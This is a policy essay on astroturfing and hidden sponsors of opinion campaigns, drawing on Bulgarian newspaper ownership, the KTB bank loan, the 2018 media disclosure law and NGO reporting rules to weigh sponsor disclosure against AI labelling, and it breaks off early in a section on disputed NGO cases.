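# Hidden sponsors of opinion campaigns: lessons from Bulgarian media and NGOs for disclosure rules on AI persuasion

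## Astroturfing, sponsor disclosure and AI labelling

In August 1985 the Washington Post quoted Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, on the many cards and letters he had received opposing a tax proposal. He said a Texan could tell "the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf", and added: "This is generated mail." AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome, and "grass roots" is the American term for ordinary citizens organising themselves. The insurance lobby had paid for the mail. According to the Post's report, quoted in Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021), the lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to stop Congress from taxing employees' fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. Many legislators working on the tax bill called the campaign overkill.

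Bentsen at most popularised the word, though he is often credited with coining it, including in a New Scientist quotation in Merriam-Webster's entry for *astroturfing*. According to Word Histories, the essayist Sam Smith used the metaphor in June 1972, when he dismissed the new populism of that year's presidential candidates as "just a bunch of salesmen hawking Astroturf". The story has also changed in the retelling. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) describes a fight over alcohol tax, whereas the 1985 report refers to insurers.

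Astroturfing, in the sense that grew out of such complaints, is a campaign that passes for the independent opinion of many people while a hidden sponsor organises it and usually pays for it. The sponsor is whoever pays for or directs the message, regardless of who writes it. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, describe political astroturfing almost as an employment relation, in which a political actor instructs and rewards agents who pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. It is less clear who wrote Bentsen's mail. Alloing and colleagues ask whether the lobby wrote the letters itself, hired others to write them, or had citizens sign a prepared text. A policyholder who signs her insurer's draft because she agrees with it is expressing her own opinion, and any deception lies in hiding that the insurer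 initiated the letter.

### Lying, lobbying and anonymity

An astroturf campaign can mislead people without making a false claim. If a drug company secretly pays fifty people to post that its medicine is safe, and the medicine is safe, the posts still mislead readers about who holds that view and why. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, say the deception lies in the fake crowd, which works on people's tendency to go along with a majority. They point out that the usual methods for spotting disinformation do not work on astroturfing, because the opinion need not be false. Conversely, Alloing and colleagues note that a politician who spreads a falsehood under his own name is not astroturfing.

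Ordinary lobbyists disclose whose interests they serve, at least to the officials they are lobbying. The distinction between lobbying and astroturfing is less clear when lobbyists recruit members of the public. *The astroturfing industry* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes a book on public affairs consultants who sell citizen participation as a professional service. These consultants give people incentives to take part, and so show legislators that a client's concerns have an organised constituency behind them. This becomes astroturfing when the consultant hides the client. Bentsen could have decided how far to discount the cards he received if each had been labelled "organised on behalf of the insurance industry".

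Anonymity alone does not make a message astroturfing. A civil servant who criticises her ministry under a pseudonym hides her name, but she truthfully presents herself as one person with one opinion. A disclosure rule has to reach the people who pay for campaigns without unmasking her. Alloing and colleagues do count it as astroturfing when an organisation poses as a private individual, even if the message is genuine.

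For the cases in between, they ask whether the sponsor is open and whether the public is real. In 2014 Bell Canada encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps and hid its role, for which it paid a fine. Friends of Glass presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles, but a public relations agency ran it for the manufacturers. Its supporters were real people whom the agency had deceived. This made it a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent but speaks for an undisclosed sponsor. In the case of the tweets that Amazon employees supposedly sent against unionisation, anyone could see whose interest the tweets served, but it was unclear whether the employees were real. On a definition that requires a hidden sponsor, the Amazon tweets are fakery but not astroturfing.

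### From sponsor to reader

A paid opinion usually involves several parties. The sponsor pays, and an intermediary (a consultancy, an advocacy platform, an NGO or an agency) turns what the sponsor wants into a campaign. A writer produces the text, which appears in an outlet such as a newspaper, a website, a social media platform or the official docket where an authority collects public comments before deciding on a rule. The reader may be a voter or the official who makes the decision.

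Suppose a quarry company wants to dig closer to a town, and the town council has asked residents for their views. The company pays for a campaign through a foreign holding firm, so a search of the local company register does not reveal the natural person who ultimately controls the business. The holding firm hires a consultancy, which founds a front group called Neighbours for Local Jobs. The group commissions forty letters from freelance writers who do not know who the sponsor is, and residents agree to sign them. The council files all forty letters as public comments, and the local news site prints six of them as readers' opinions. A councillor reading the file would take the letters for the independent views of forty residents.

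Hardly anyone in the middle of this chain has to lie to keep the sponsor hidden. The news site can truthfully report that the letters came through Neighbours for Local Jobs, and the group can truthfully name the consultancy that runs its office. A disclosure duty that applies to only one organisation in the chain reveals only the next one up, and a sponsor can add another for the price of registering a company.

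Real sponsorship chains can look much like the one in the quarry example. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign against data centre construction in the United States. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in English and Chinese, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds on several platforms. OpenAI judged that they likely belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government. If that is right, the campaign had a government sponsor, a company as intermediary, ChatGPT as writer and the platforms as outlets.

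### Naming the sponsor and labelling the machine

Sponsor disclosure is a duty to tell the public who paid for or directed a message. AI labelling is a duty to tell the public that a machine wrote or altered it. A publisher can comply perfectly with a labelling rule and never mention the sponsor. The quarry's campaign could take any of four forms:

| | Sponsor named | Sponsor hidden |
|---|---|---|
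| **Human writer** | The quarry's director signs a letter to the newspaper. Readers know whose interest it serves, and there is no machine to label. | Freelancers write the forty letters. Sponsor disclosure would expose the quarry; AI labelling does not apply. |
| **Machine writer** | The company prints a leaflet under its own logo, drafted by a language model. From an AI label readers would learn how the company drafted it. They already know who is speaking. | A language model writes the forty letters. From an AI label readers would learn about the machine and nothing about the quarry. |

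The cases in the right-hand column are astroturfing, whether a person or an AI writes the text. An AI label can also single out the wrong person. It would apply to a resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own objection to the quarry, even though she has no sponsor, but not to the freelancer whom a sponsor pays for each letter written without AI.

In a case from August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts originating in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). According to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write comments and posts, mostly in English, for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Telegram and Substack. Even if every post had carried an AI label, readers could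 still have believed the institute's description of itself.

An American example is weaker as evidence. In April 2026 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode received a request for comment from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot and the site AI-generated, and found links to Targeted Victory, a firm it places at the centre of OpenAI's political spending. According to its headline, a super PAC (an American political fund that may raise unlimited sums) that it attributes to OpenAI "appears to be funding" the site. This allegation is based on connections between firms, not proof of payment.

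AI labelling is difficult when the publisher does not volunteer the label, because machine-written posts can be hard to detect. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on eleven controversial topics, using both standard models and models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model. Under ideal conditions, a trained detector recognised the standard models' posts with up to 99% accuracy, but it did much worse on the fine-tuned models' posts. In a study, 250 participants judged correctly only 54% of the time when the machine-written posts came from a fine-tuned model, which is close to chance. The experiment used models from 2024, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be easier to detect.

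### The trail that paid writers left

Sponsor disclosure rules depend on someone being able to identify sponsors who don't disclose. Until recently, hiring writers often exposed these sponsors, because a large campaign needed many writers, paying them left invoices, and some employees talked.

Hired writers can also be detected from what they post. Schoch and colleagues explain this with principal–agent theory, which deals with the difficulty of getting someone to do a job you cannot watch. The sponsor wants varied and convincing posts, but the writers want to finish quickly, so they copy messages instead of composing new ones. Accounts in the same campaign therefore post identical messages almost simultaneously, keep office hours and fall quiet on days off. To test the idea, they took the campaigns that Twitter had made public by February 2021, added one by the South Korean secret service,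 and linked any two accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a short time, preferably one minute. On average, this method identified 74% of a campaign's accounts. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it identified more than 80%, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary users. A genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination, which participants coordinated openly, looked no different from ordinary traffic.

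A language model removes the reason for copying letters. The fortieth takes no more effort than the first, it can differ from the others in tone and detail, and a program can post it at any hour. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), the technology would let a single operator run thousands of AI personas that need minimal human oversight and could evade detectors of suspicious similarity by keeping stable identities and adapting to replies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such swarms from campaigns in which people use generative AI to manage many accounts. The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026, whose operators wrote prompts in Chinese and Russian, look like the human-run kind.

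Campaigns of that kind still leave part of the old trail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, which somebody has to set up. The AI provider may hold a new kind of record, since OpenAI could see what the operators asked for and in which language. But a sponsor who runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no such record. Coordination is also still detectable. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted campaigns of GPT-written messages in real social media data and found them by combining a text detector with patterns of time, user and topic.

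Grimme's method, like that of Schoch and colleagues, identifies suspicious accounts or messages but not their sponsor. A bookkeeper or a disgruntled freelancer could name the sponsor. If a campaign no longer needs freelancers and hardly needs a bookkeeper, a disclosure duty may in practice bind only the sponsors who would have named themselves anyway.

### Why Bulgaria

Bulgaria had much of this difficulty when people still did the writing. An EU member, it has had media ownership disclosure rules since 2010. Media Pluralism Monitor's *Bulgaria 2026* (2026), a country report from a Europe-wide assessment of risks to the media, found that despite these rules and the ownership registers, the information does not effectively reach the public, least of all for online outlets. It scored the risk to market plurality at 79%, the highest of its four areas, and noted that Bulgaria has not designated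 an authority for the ownership database that the European Media Freedom Act requires. The Bulgarian cases therefore show where a duty to disclose can fail even when sponsors have to pay people. They are an imperfect guide to countries with stronger regulators, because some of the fault may lie with enforcement rather than the duty itself.

In April 2026 Bulgaria held its eighth parliamentary election since 2021. A coalition government led by GERB, the party of the former prime minister Boyko Borissov, had resigned on 11 December 2025 after mass protests over corruption and the draft budget, three weeks before the country adopted the euro. Rumen Radev, president for nine years, stepped down in January to run for parliament. On 19 April his new coalition, Progressive Bulgaria, won 44.6% of the vote and 131 of the 240 seats, the first outright majority since 1997, according to The Sofia Globe's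 *Bulgaria’s CEC announces seat distribution after April 19 parliamentary election*. GERB and its ally won 13.4%, and We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria, a liberal anti-corruption alliance, won 12.6%.

Two smaller parties matter here despite their size. Delyan Peevski leads the Movement for Rights and Freedoms – New Beginning, which won 7.1% of the vote. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian elections* (2026) notes that he is under sanctions through the Magnitsky Act, an American law against corruption and human rights abuses. These sanctions are administrative and are not a criminal conviction. Vazrazhdane (Revival), a pro-Russian party that fell to 4.3%, has repeatedly introduced a foreign agents bill to register and restrict people and organisations that receive money from abroad.

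Iliana Iotova, Radev's former vice president, succeeded him as president and won her own term in the runoff of 1 November 2026 with 57.58% of the vote (Xinhua, *Iotova wins Bulgarian presidential runoff*, 2026). Radev has led the government since May. After his first hundred days, the Warsaw research centre OSW found no sign of fundamental reform at home or of a quick reckoning with earlier governments (*Za, a nawet przeciw. 100 dni rządu Radewa w Bułgarii*, 2026).

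## Bulgaria's bank-financed newspapers and its media ownership register

In July 2007 Irena Krasteva, a former head of the Bulgarian state lottery, bought the dailies Monitor and Telegraph and the weekly Politika. She is the mother of Delyan Peevski, who lost a post as deputy minister that spring and soon got another. She paid with a loan from Corporate Commercial Bank, known by its Bulgarian initials as KTB. The bank's majority owner, Tsvetan Vassilev, later denied ever investing in her newspapers, and only a records request established where the money had come from.

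### A loan and half the shares

In *About the Short Memory of Banker Tsvetan Vassilev, Again*, Tchobanov and Yordanov of the investigative site Bivol reconstructed the purchase from the trade register. They found that Krasteva's company, New Bulgarian Media Group Holding, was registered on 4 July 2007, that she received the KTB loan on 12 July, and that the company bought the papers at the end of the month. In August the holding became a joint-stock company, half owned by a company belonging to Krasteva and half by Vives. Vives owned shares in KTB, and its sole owner at the end of 2007 also sat on the holding's board.

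By the end of 2008 Vives's half had passed to TC-IME, a company with a 24% stake in KTB. TC-IME belonged to Vassilev's firm Bromak, partly through a subsidiary. A reader tracing Monitor's ownership that December would have had to go from the publisher through the holding, TC-IME and Bromak to reach Vassilev. In March 2009 the holding bought out TC-IME, and Krasteva became sole owner.

KTB had its money back by November 2007, which was quick for newspapers that made little profit. According to a prosecutors' decree quoted in Bivol's *Notorious Lawmaker’s Family Has Loans from Collapsed Bank*, the holding first sold its subsidiaries' shares in United Bulgarian Newspapers, a company on whose board both Krasteva and Vassilev sat, to another company of theirs. TC-IME and a Krasteva company had each put six million leva (about €3 million) into the buyer. Bivol concludes that KTB money repaid the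 KTB loan. It supports this for Vassilev's half with TC-IME's large borrowings from the bank, but for Krasteva's half it can only raise the possibility of a second loan that never became public. Vassilev says that was the scheme, but he is not a neutral witness.

A bank that lends to a publisher on ordinary terms is a creditor, not a sponsor of the publisher's opinions. Vassilev's half share suggests a closer relationship, as does a remark he made on television in December 2011. He denied having invested in Krasteva's media but said that, because they were friendly to him, they "help me and defend my positions".

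The papers were also friendly to governments. Tchobanov and Yordanov describe how the papers backed the ruling three-party coalition until the July 2009 election, switched on election night to praising the winner, Boyko Borissov, and switched again around the early election of May 2013. Meanwhile, state-owned companies kept much of their money in KTB. The bank held 70% of the money of companies under the economy ministry at the end of March 2010, according to figures the newspaper Sega obtained from the authorities. Tchobanov and Yordanov argue that state deposits paid for newspapers, the newspapers gained political influence, and that influence brought in more deposits. The deposits and the loan are on record, but the claim that one was given in return for the other is inferred from their timing.

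In a cable that Bivol published in 2011, the US ambassador, Nancy McEldowney, described a practice closer to astroturfing. She reported that the group had recently printed the same article in all its newspapers, apparently to attack business and political enemies, and had done so at least twice before. A reader who saw the article in two papers could have thought that two newsrooms had made the same judgement. Schoch and colleagues also used identical messages to find campaigns on Twitter. Much of the cable is openly hearsay, such as the statement that the group is "rumored" to belong to companies close to Peevski's party, but anyone with access to a newspaper archive could check whether the papers had printed the same article.

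### Denials, a decree and a collapse

Vassilev's public statements varied. In an October 2011 interview with Leaders Magazine, he did not deny that KTB invested in media. Two months later he called such investments "rather rumors". He then told Deutsche Welle that he had never, in any form, invested in the newspapers of Krasteva's group, and admitted only to a minority interest in the television channel TV7. The shareholder records for December 2008 contradict him. KTB's own denial, made to the news site OFFNews in September 2013, is harder to dispute. The bank said it owned no media, directly or through a company. Krasteva had bought out TC-IME long before then, and the denial did not address lending.

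Tchobanov and Yordanov report that Peevski called the newspapers "my media", although his mother was the owner on record. Markova writes in *The KTB State* that KTB provided most of the finance for each of the family's acquisitions after 2007, and that official records did not name Peevski as the direct owner of any of them. The book is the result of a two-year investigation by six journalists, and Peevski declined to be interviewed for it.

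The authorities had known about the loan since 2009. A member of parliament, Milko Dimitrov, had asked prosecutors to find out how a former lottery director could afford so many newspapers. They traced the money to KTB and found that the collateral was 51.11% of the shares in each company she was buying. Newspaper readers learned none of this until 2012, when Bivol obtained the decree from parliament through a request under the Access to Public Information Act. By then, five years had passed since the purchase and more than four since the repayment.

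Two years later, in June 2014, depositors ran on the bank, and it lost its licence that November after an audit led to write-downs of 4.2 billion leva. The deposit guarantee fund hired the consultants AlixPartners to trace the money. They estimated that companies linked to Vassilev had received 2.5 billion leva in loans, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s CCB gave 2.5B leva loans to Vassilev firms, probe finds*. Some borrowers had lent the money on to companies that were not customers of the bank, which obscured who finally received it. These findings prove nothing further about Monitor, but they show that even someone allowed to read the bank's books could not have identified the final recipients of these loans from them. AlixPartners refused to endorse the Bulgarian translation of its report, the version the bank's receivers published.

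After falling out with Peevski in 2014, Vassilev changed his story and said on television that he had provided bank money for Peevski's business projects. When Markova's team interviewed him in Belgrade in 2016, he was fighting extradition on charges of leading an organised criminal group, so he had good reason to blame others too. However, his later account agrees with the decree that there was a loan in 2007, which he had earlier denied.

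The prosecutor in the KTB case, Ivan Geshev, and Yordan Tsonev, a member of parliament from Peevski's party, both said that Peevski had no connection with the bank through loans and had done nothing wrong. Bivol calls this manipulative. The claim about loans may be literally true, since the borrower was Peevski's mother. The indictment charged neither Peevski nor his mother.

### A sale with an unclear seller

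*Bulgaria*, a country report on media ownership (Zankova and Tsoncheva, 2023), says that Peevski sold his media in 2020 to United Group, a telecommunications and media company based in Amsterdam. But United Group announced the deal on 27 January 2021, and SeeNews (2021) named the seller as a Bulgarian company, Intrust, without mentioning Peevski. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Newspapers*, Krasteva's group owned Monitor until 2014 and United Group bought it in 2021; the guide lists no owner for the years between.

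The business weekly Capital (2021) called them Peevski's newspapers. It saw "no apparent business reason" for United Group, which was also acquiring Nova TV, to want them, and considered them more of a liability. United Group's chief executive said they added the print component the company lacked, and the company described Telegraph as the country's largest daily by circulation. PYMNTS reported that the competition commission approved the purchase because it saw no threat to competition. Bulgarian law did not require the commission to consider the deal's effect on editorial independence.

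Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Bulgaria* reports that, before they were sold, Monitor and Telegraph kept supporting Borissov's government and the prosecutors but stopped attacking their opponents. Dozens of articles then disappeared from Monitor's archive, some praising Peevski and others attacking his critics. This is consistent with an owner preparing to sell. Neither the deletions nor Capital's puzzlement is evidence that Peevski kept any control afterwards.

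### A duty that mayors did not enforce

Bulgaria first tried to put newspaper owners on record while Krasteva's group was still expanding. In October 2010 parliament amended the *Act on Compulsory Deposit of Printed and Other Works* (2000), a law mostly about how many copies of a book a publisher must send to the National Library. According to the Bulgarian National Assembly's *National Assembly imposes new rules* (2010), the amendment required newspaper and magazine publishers to name their actual owner in the first issue of each year and send a copy to the Ministry of Culture. The actual owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, so naming a holding company was not enough. The fine was 1,000 to 2,000 leva for a first offence and 3,000 to 5,000 for a repeated one. Parliament put mayors in charge of enforcement and let municipalities keep the fines.

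Alexander Kashumov, who heads the legal team of the Access to Information Programme, reports in *Squeezing Independent Media with the Law's Help* that the ministry's register listed 105 print titles in 2010, 112 in 2012 and 150 in November 2013. By September 2016 the number had fallen back to 105, and mayors had not imposed any fines.

Kashumov's examples suggest that newspaper closures alone do not explain why the register shrank. Trud, one of the best-known dailies, registered in 2011 but had disappeared from the register by 2016, and the weekly Galeria appeared briefly in 2013. He writes that many high-circulation titles were missing and nobody asked why. The register was so deep in the ministry's website that he could find it only through his own organisation's search portal.

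Relying on mayors to fine outlets for secrecy cannot have helped enforcement, because a mayor who buys coverage from the local paper has little reason to fine it. In *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, a study for the International Press Institute and the Media and Journalism Research Center, Dzhambazova (2025) found that city governments used public money to favour friendly outlets.

### Peevski's disclosure law

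Early in 2018 four members of parliament from the Movement for Rights and Freedoms, including Peevski, introduced a bill to create a much broader disclosure duty. Peevski said that society expected media to be as transparent as possible, and that the bill would stop certain outlets "mainly funded by persons under investigation or by foreign grants" from speculating about ownership. According to the monitoring project Mapping Media Freedom (2018), Reporters Without Borders at the time attributed to him six newspapers and unofficial control of nearly 80% of the Bulgarian press. That percentage is an allegation of influence, which no ownership record could confirm or refute.

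The draft that parliament approved in principle in July 2018 did not require outlets to declare bank loans. The Union of Bulgarian Journalists objected that it would continue to hide preferential lending by banks, and the omission was conspicuous in a bill with Peevski's name on it. Parliament then changed the text so that "funding" includes "all loans and bank credits" that an outlet has received. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian Parliament approves controversial ‘Peevski’ media law* reports that all parties except the Socialists voted for the final version on 1 November 2018; Peevski was absent.

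Article 7a contains the main duty. By 30 June each year, every outlet must send the Ministry of Culture an electronic declaration that covers:

- the actual owner, and whether that person holds public office;
- any funding from the previous calendar year, with the amount, the grounds and the identity of whoever provided it;
- the value of all contracts with state or local authorities, companies they part-own and political parties, of advertising contracts with businesses in regulated sectors, and of contracts with money from EU structural funds, international financial institutions or donors;
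- the fact that somebody other than the owner really controls the content or editorial policy, if that is the case.

A declaration that lacks the required information counts as not submitted. The outlet must also name its owner on its website and report a change of owner within seven days. Article 7b requires newspaper distributors to declare their owners and number of retail outlets, and Article 7c requires the ministry to publish the declarations in a public register. An outlet that fails to comply is fined 10,000 to 15,000 leva (about €5,000 to €7,500), or 20,000 to 30,000 leva for a repeated offence. Ministry officials establish the violation, and the minister or an authorised official imposes the fine.

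The law covers online news services but exempts social networks and personal blogs (Nikolova, 2019, *Disclosure of ownership and funding of media service providers*). It would therefore mostly not have covered the campaign for the International Burke Institute, which ran largely on social networks. When the ministry cannot identify an offender, it must ask the interior ministry for help and post a notice on its own website. The law provides little else for dealing with anonymous sites that never register.

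### Krasteva's loan under the new rules

If these rules had applied in 2007, the publisher of Monitor would have had until 30 June 2008 to file its declaration. By then Krasteva had owned the paper for eleven months and had repaid the loan seven months earlier. A disclosure this late can still help historians and prosecutors, but it would have come too late for people reading the paper in the autumn of 2007.

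The declaration might have left the loan out anyway. KTB lent Krasteva the money to buy the newspapers, and the publisher of Monitor was a subsidiary of her holding company. The Act requires an outlet to declare the funding it received, and a publisher could argue that it had received nothing because the money went to the previous owners. Dzhambazova notes that the 2018 amendments are open to several interpretations and give no clear instructions on which funding an outlet must declare. The clause on bank credits closes the gap that the journalists' union complained about and that the KTB loan had made notorious, but on a narrow reading it would not cover that loan.

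The question about the owner would have worked somewhat better, because Krasteva would have had to be named. The records for the other half of the shares led to the sole owner of Vives at the end of 2007, and to Vassilev only a year later. Anton Kutev, a Socialist member of parliament, predicted in 2018 that big businesspeople would evade the law through chains of companies. The law still requires the person at the end of the chain to be named, but the outlet fills in the form itself, and an official who doubts the answer has to follow the chain as Bivol did.

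The clause on editorial control is the most ambitious part of the law and comes closest to sponsor disclosure, because it covers whoever directs the message as well as whoever owns the company. It would have applied to Peevski if he ran the papers he called his own. But it depends almost entirely on honest reporting, because an instruction to an editor may be given by phone and leave no record, unlike share ownership.

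### Who has to declare what

Writing before the final vote, Kashumov objected mainly that the bill would expose the wrong people. It required outlets to declare grants and other money they received for nothing in return, but treated almost everything else as ordinary business income. He argued that state institutions had cut critical outlets off from public money, so these outlets depended on grants and donations, while papers with rich owners could live on loans and advertising. He also warned that one fine could destroy a small local outlet, and argued that a minister should not impose it because the press is supposed to criticise the government.

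The final text answers part of the objection, as becomes clear when it is applied to the usual ways of financing an outlet:

| Money | Duty under the final text |
|---|---|
| Grant or donation | The outlet declares the amount, the grounds and the giver. |
| Bank loan to the outlet | The outlet declares it, although the 2018 bill had left it out. |
| Bank loan to the person who buys the outlet | No express duty. |
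| Advertising contract with a ministry or municipality | The outlet declares the contract and its value. |
| The same advertising, bought through a media agency | No express duty, since the outlet's contract is with the agency. |
| Advertising by a private company | The outlet declares it only if the advertiser's business is a regulated one. |

The last row matters most for Kashumov's argument. A businessman who wants to keep a loss-making newspaper alive can have his companies buy advertising in it, and the register will not show this unless the companies work in a regulated sector. Zankova and Tsoncheva cite a 2021 review by the Open Parliament blog, which found that contracts with private companies are missing because they count as trade secrets, and that the sums in the register are much lower than what the media have to spend. A foundation that gives an investigative site as much as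 the businessman spends on advertising must be named. The law sets no minimum, so as worded it requires a site like Bivol to identify even a reader who makes a small monthly donation.

Kashumov was wrong about one part of the final law, since an oligarch's bank loan to his newspaper must now be declared, but he was right that grants are easier to see than patronage. According to Dzhambazova, critics still say the law disproportionately affects outlets that depend on donations and grants, while the authorities neglect its broader requirements.

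### Declarations and fines since 2018

Counts like Kashumov's are hard to find for the years after 2018, but several studies describe the register. Zankova, Tsoncheva and Indzhov (2025), in *Bulgaria*, examined the official records of a sample of outlets for the Euromedia Ownership Monitor. For the regional newspaper Marica, a 2019 declaration in the Commercial Register named different owners from the ministry's register. The daily 24 Chasa displayed the logo of Media Group Bulgaria on its website, but the ministry listed a company called 168 Chasa as its direct owner. Most outlets' financial information was from 2022 or 2023. As Kutev had predicted, the final individual owner was often missing for companies with foreign parents and long chains of shareholders.

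The same study describes penalties for non-compliance as "rare or non-existent" and says the declarations are not published. The European Commission's July 2026 report on the rule of law in Bulgaria, however, refers to a public register based on those declarations. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Zankova and colleagues used the ministry's register themselves, so some of the information is public, but it is incomplete and out of date.

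Dzhambazova found that many outlets do not declare their ownership and funding as the law requires, and that the ministry lacks the staff and money to check the declarations it receives. Raising the maximum fine sixfold and moving enforcement from town halls to a ministry seem to have changed little. The situation is better in broadcasting. The regulator, the Council for Electronic Media, told the Commission that it monitors radio and television companies and penalises violations. It has no such power over newspapers or most online media.

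Some outlets may be missing from the register because their publishers were careless, not because a secret sponsor controls them. Kashumov recalls that in the early days many publishers did not know whether or how to file. But readers cannot tell carelessness from concealment while the ministry treats both the same way.

### The state as a hidden advertiser

Governments can be sponsors too. Bulgarian authorities can buy media advertising without holding a tender, and Dzhambazova describes how they sign contracts directly with outlets or go through media agencies, often on confidential terms. Many refuse to tell journalists how much they spend. Some of what they buy does not look like advertising, because outlets often run paid articles without clearly separating them from news. A town hall that pays for a flattering report of this kind is doing what the quarry company did with its forty letters,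 but with taxpayers' money. The Commission's report mentions contracts in which public authorities expressly forbade an outlet to publish anything that would damage their reputation. Labels on articles cannot reveal what an outlet has agreed not to publish.

Since December 2023, public bodies have had to publish what they pay to media companies. They do not have to disclose contracts below €5,000 or money that passes through an agency, so they can avoid the rule by splitting a contract or hiring an agency. Press organisations told the Commission that the tourism ministry publishes monthly figures for its advertising on large online platforms, but that other state bodies have not met their obligations.

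The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, became fully applicable in August 2025. Article 6 requires news media to disclose who owns them and how much they earn from state advertising, including advertising by governments outside the EU, and provides for a national ownership database. Article 25 requires authorities to award state advertising by transparent, objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory criteria. The EU rules are narrower than the Bulgarian law in one respect, since Article 6 does not require outlets to disclose bank loans or private donors. But they also place duties on the authorities that buy advertising, while the 2018 Bulgarian amendments left disclosure largely to the outlets.

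As a regulation, the European act binds Bulgaria without a national statute, but someone still has to keep the ownership database and supervise state advertising spending. Media Pluralism Monitor found in 2026 that Bulgaria had not implemented Article 25 and, according to the Commission, raised the country's risk rating for ownership transparency to medium-high. *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (Dzhambazova, 2026), which covers events up to October, reports no change in the rules on ownership or state advertising.

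The Commission was more favourable, recording "some further progress" on state advertising on the basis of amendments that were still being drafted. Under these amendments, outlets would publish their income from public advertising, authorities would publish their annual spending, and the broadcasting regulator would analyse the figures. If authorities had to include what they spend through agencies, this would close the easiest way around the present rules. The Ministry of Culture's working group was due to finish the bill by the end of September 2026, but no text had appeared by mid-October. The ministry still expected it to be adopted by the end of the year. Radev's government is the first to include media reform in its programme, with a deadline of the end of 2027.

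### The closing of the company register

Bulgaria is preparing to open up media ownership data while restricting access to company ownership data. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on two cases against Luxembourg's company register, brought by a businessman and a company called Sovim. The court struck down a requirement in a 2018 EU directive that member states let anyone look up the actual owners of companies. It held that public access to this data seriously interferes with privacy and the protection of personal data, and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. It accepted that journalists and civil society organisations working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in access.

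Bulgaria has for now kept open the data on companies' actual owners in its Commercial Register. It will end free access by 17 December 2027, according to Соколова and Николов (2026) in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС*, an article in the online newspaper Mediapool. After that, only certain categories of people will be able to consult the data.

The media law will still require newspapers and news sites such as Monitor to name their owners, but most people will no longer be able to check those declarations against the Commercial Register. Public relations consultancies, advertisers and the companies behind front groups are not media providers, so they file no declaration with the Ministry of Culture. The Commercial Register is the main public source on who is behind them. Journalists may keep their access, but the court recognised an interest in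 money laundering, which is not quite the same as an interest in who pays for an opinion.

Bivol exposed Krasteva's loan without a register of actual owners. Its reporters spent weeks on shareholder records and a document that parliament released on request. KTB and three other banks complained about Bivol to the central bank after it published an American cable on Bulgarian banking. Legal access to information is also under pressure. Media Pluralism Monitor reports new restrictions on access to notarial deeds in the property register, which investigative journalists use heavily. According to the Commission, a July 2025 draft amendment to the Access to Public Information Act would have removed a duty on public bodies to publish information online.

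BTA's *Bulgaria Remains among EU Countries with Most Serious Media Freedom Deficits* reports that in September 2025 a delegation of press freedom groups asked the government for a media ownership register that works, is up to date and is easy for the public to use. If both timetables hold, the reform meant to provide it will be due two weeks after the public loses access to the names of companies' actual owners.

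## Bulgarian NGOs: disputed funding and the laws proposed in response

Many Bulgarian NGOs have to account publicly for their donors, although the case for a foreign agents law depends largely on the idea that they do not. Companies can buy advertising in Bulgarian newspapers without telling the public whose opinions they are paying for.

### What an NGO has to report

The Non-Profit Legal Persons Act, in force since January 2001, recognises two kinds of NGO. A private-benefit organisation serves its members or another defined group, while a public-benefit organisation has a broader purpose. Both file an annual financial report with the Registry Agency. Public-benefit organisations must also file a public report on their activities.

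According to *The Law Against Civil Liberties* by the Bulgarian Center for Not-for-Profit Law (BCNL), these reports include information on donors, the purpose of their money and what it achieved. BCNL is an interested party, since it is a public-benefit foundation itself and has campaigned against the foreign agents bill. But ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes much the same reporting duty in its *Opinion on the Draft Act on the Registration of Foreign Agents* (2025).

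Article 40 of the Act requires data on donors and on the type, value and purpose of their donations. It does not expressly require a full list of names, and BCNL notes that data protection law protects information about ordinary people. A reader can therefore expect to learn that a foundation gave money, but perhaps not who the private donors were.

Other reports go to the authorities rather than the public. NGOs file with the National Revenue Agency and the National Statistical Institute, and most have duties under anti-money-laundering rules. According to BCNL's chapter on Bulgaria in European Civic Forum's *Civic Space Report 2026* (2026), an NGO with an annual turnover above €25,000 must assess its own risk of being used for money laundering or terrorist financing and adopt internal rules. BCNL points out that ordinary companies have no such duty.

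This still leaves room for a front group. If Neighbours for Local Jobs, the quarry's group in the earlier example, registered as a private-benefit association, it would publish its accounts but not the activity report that lists donors. A public-benefit group reports only once a year, possibly long after the council has voted. The Registry Agency can be strict about paperwork, and in 2025 it refused 240 of 283 applications to register a foundation, but a correctly completed form may still leave out donors.

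### Three disputed cases

In January 2012 thousands of Bulgarians protested against hydraulic fracturing, which extracts gas from shale by forcing water, sand and chemicals into the rock. The government had given the American company Chevron a permit to explore in the north-east, an important grain-growing region. The government cancelled the permit, and on 18 January parliament banned the method by 166 votes to 6.

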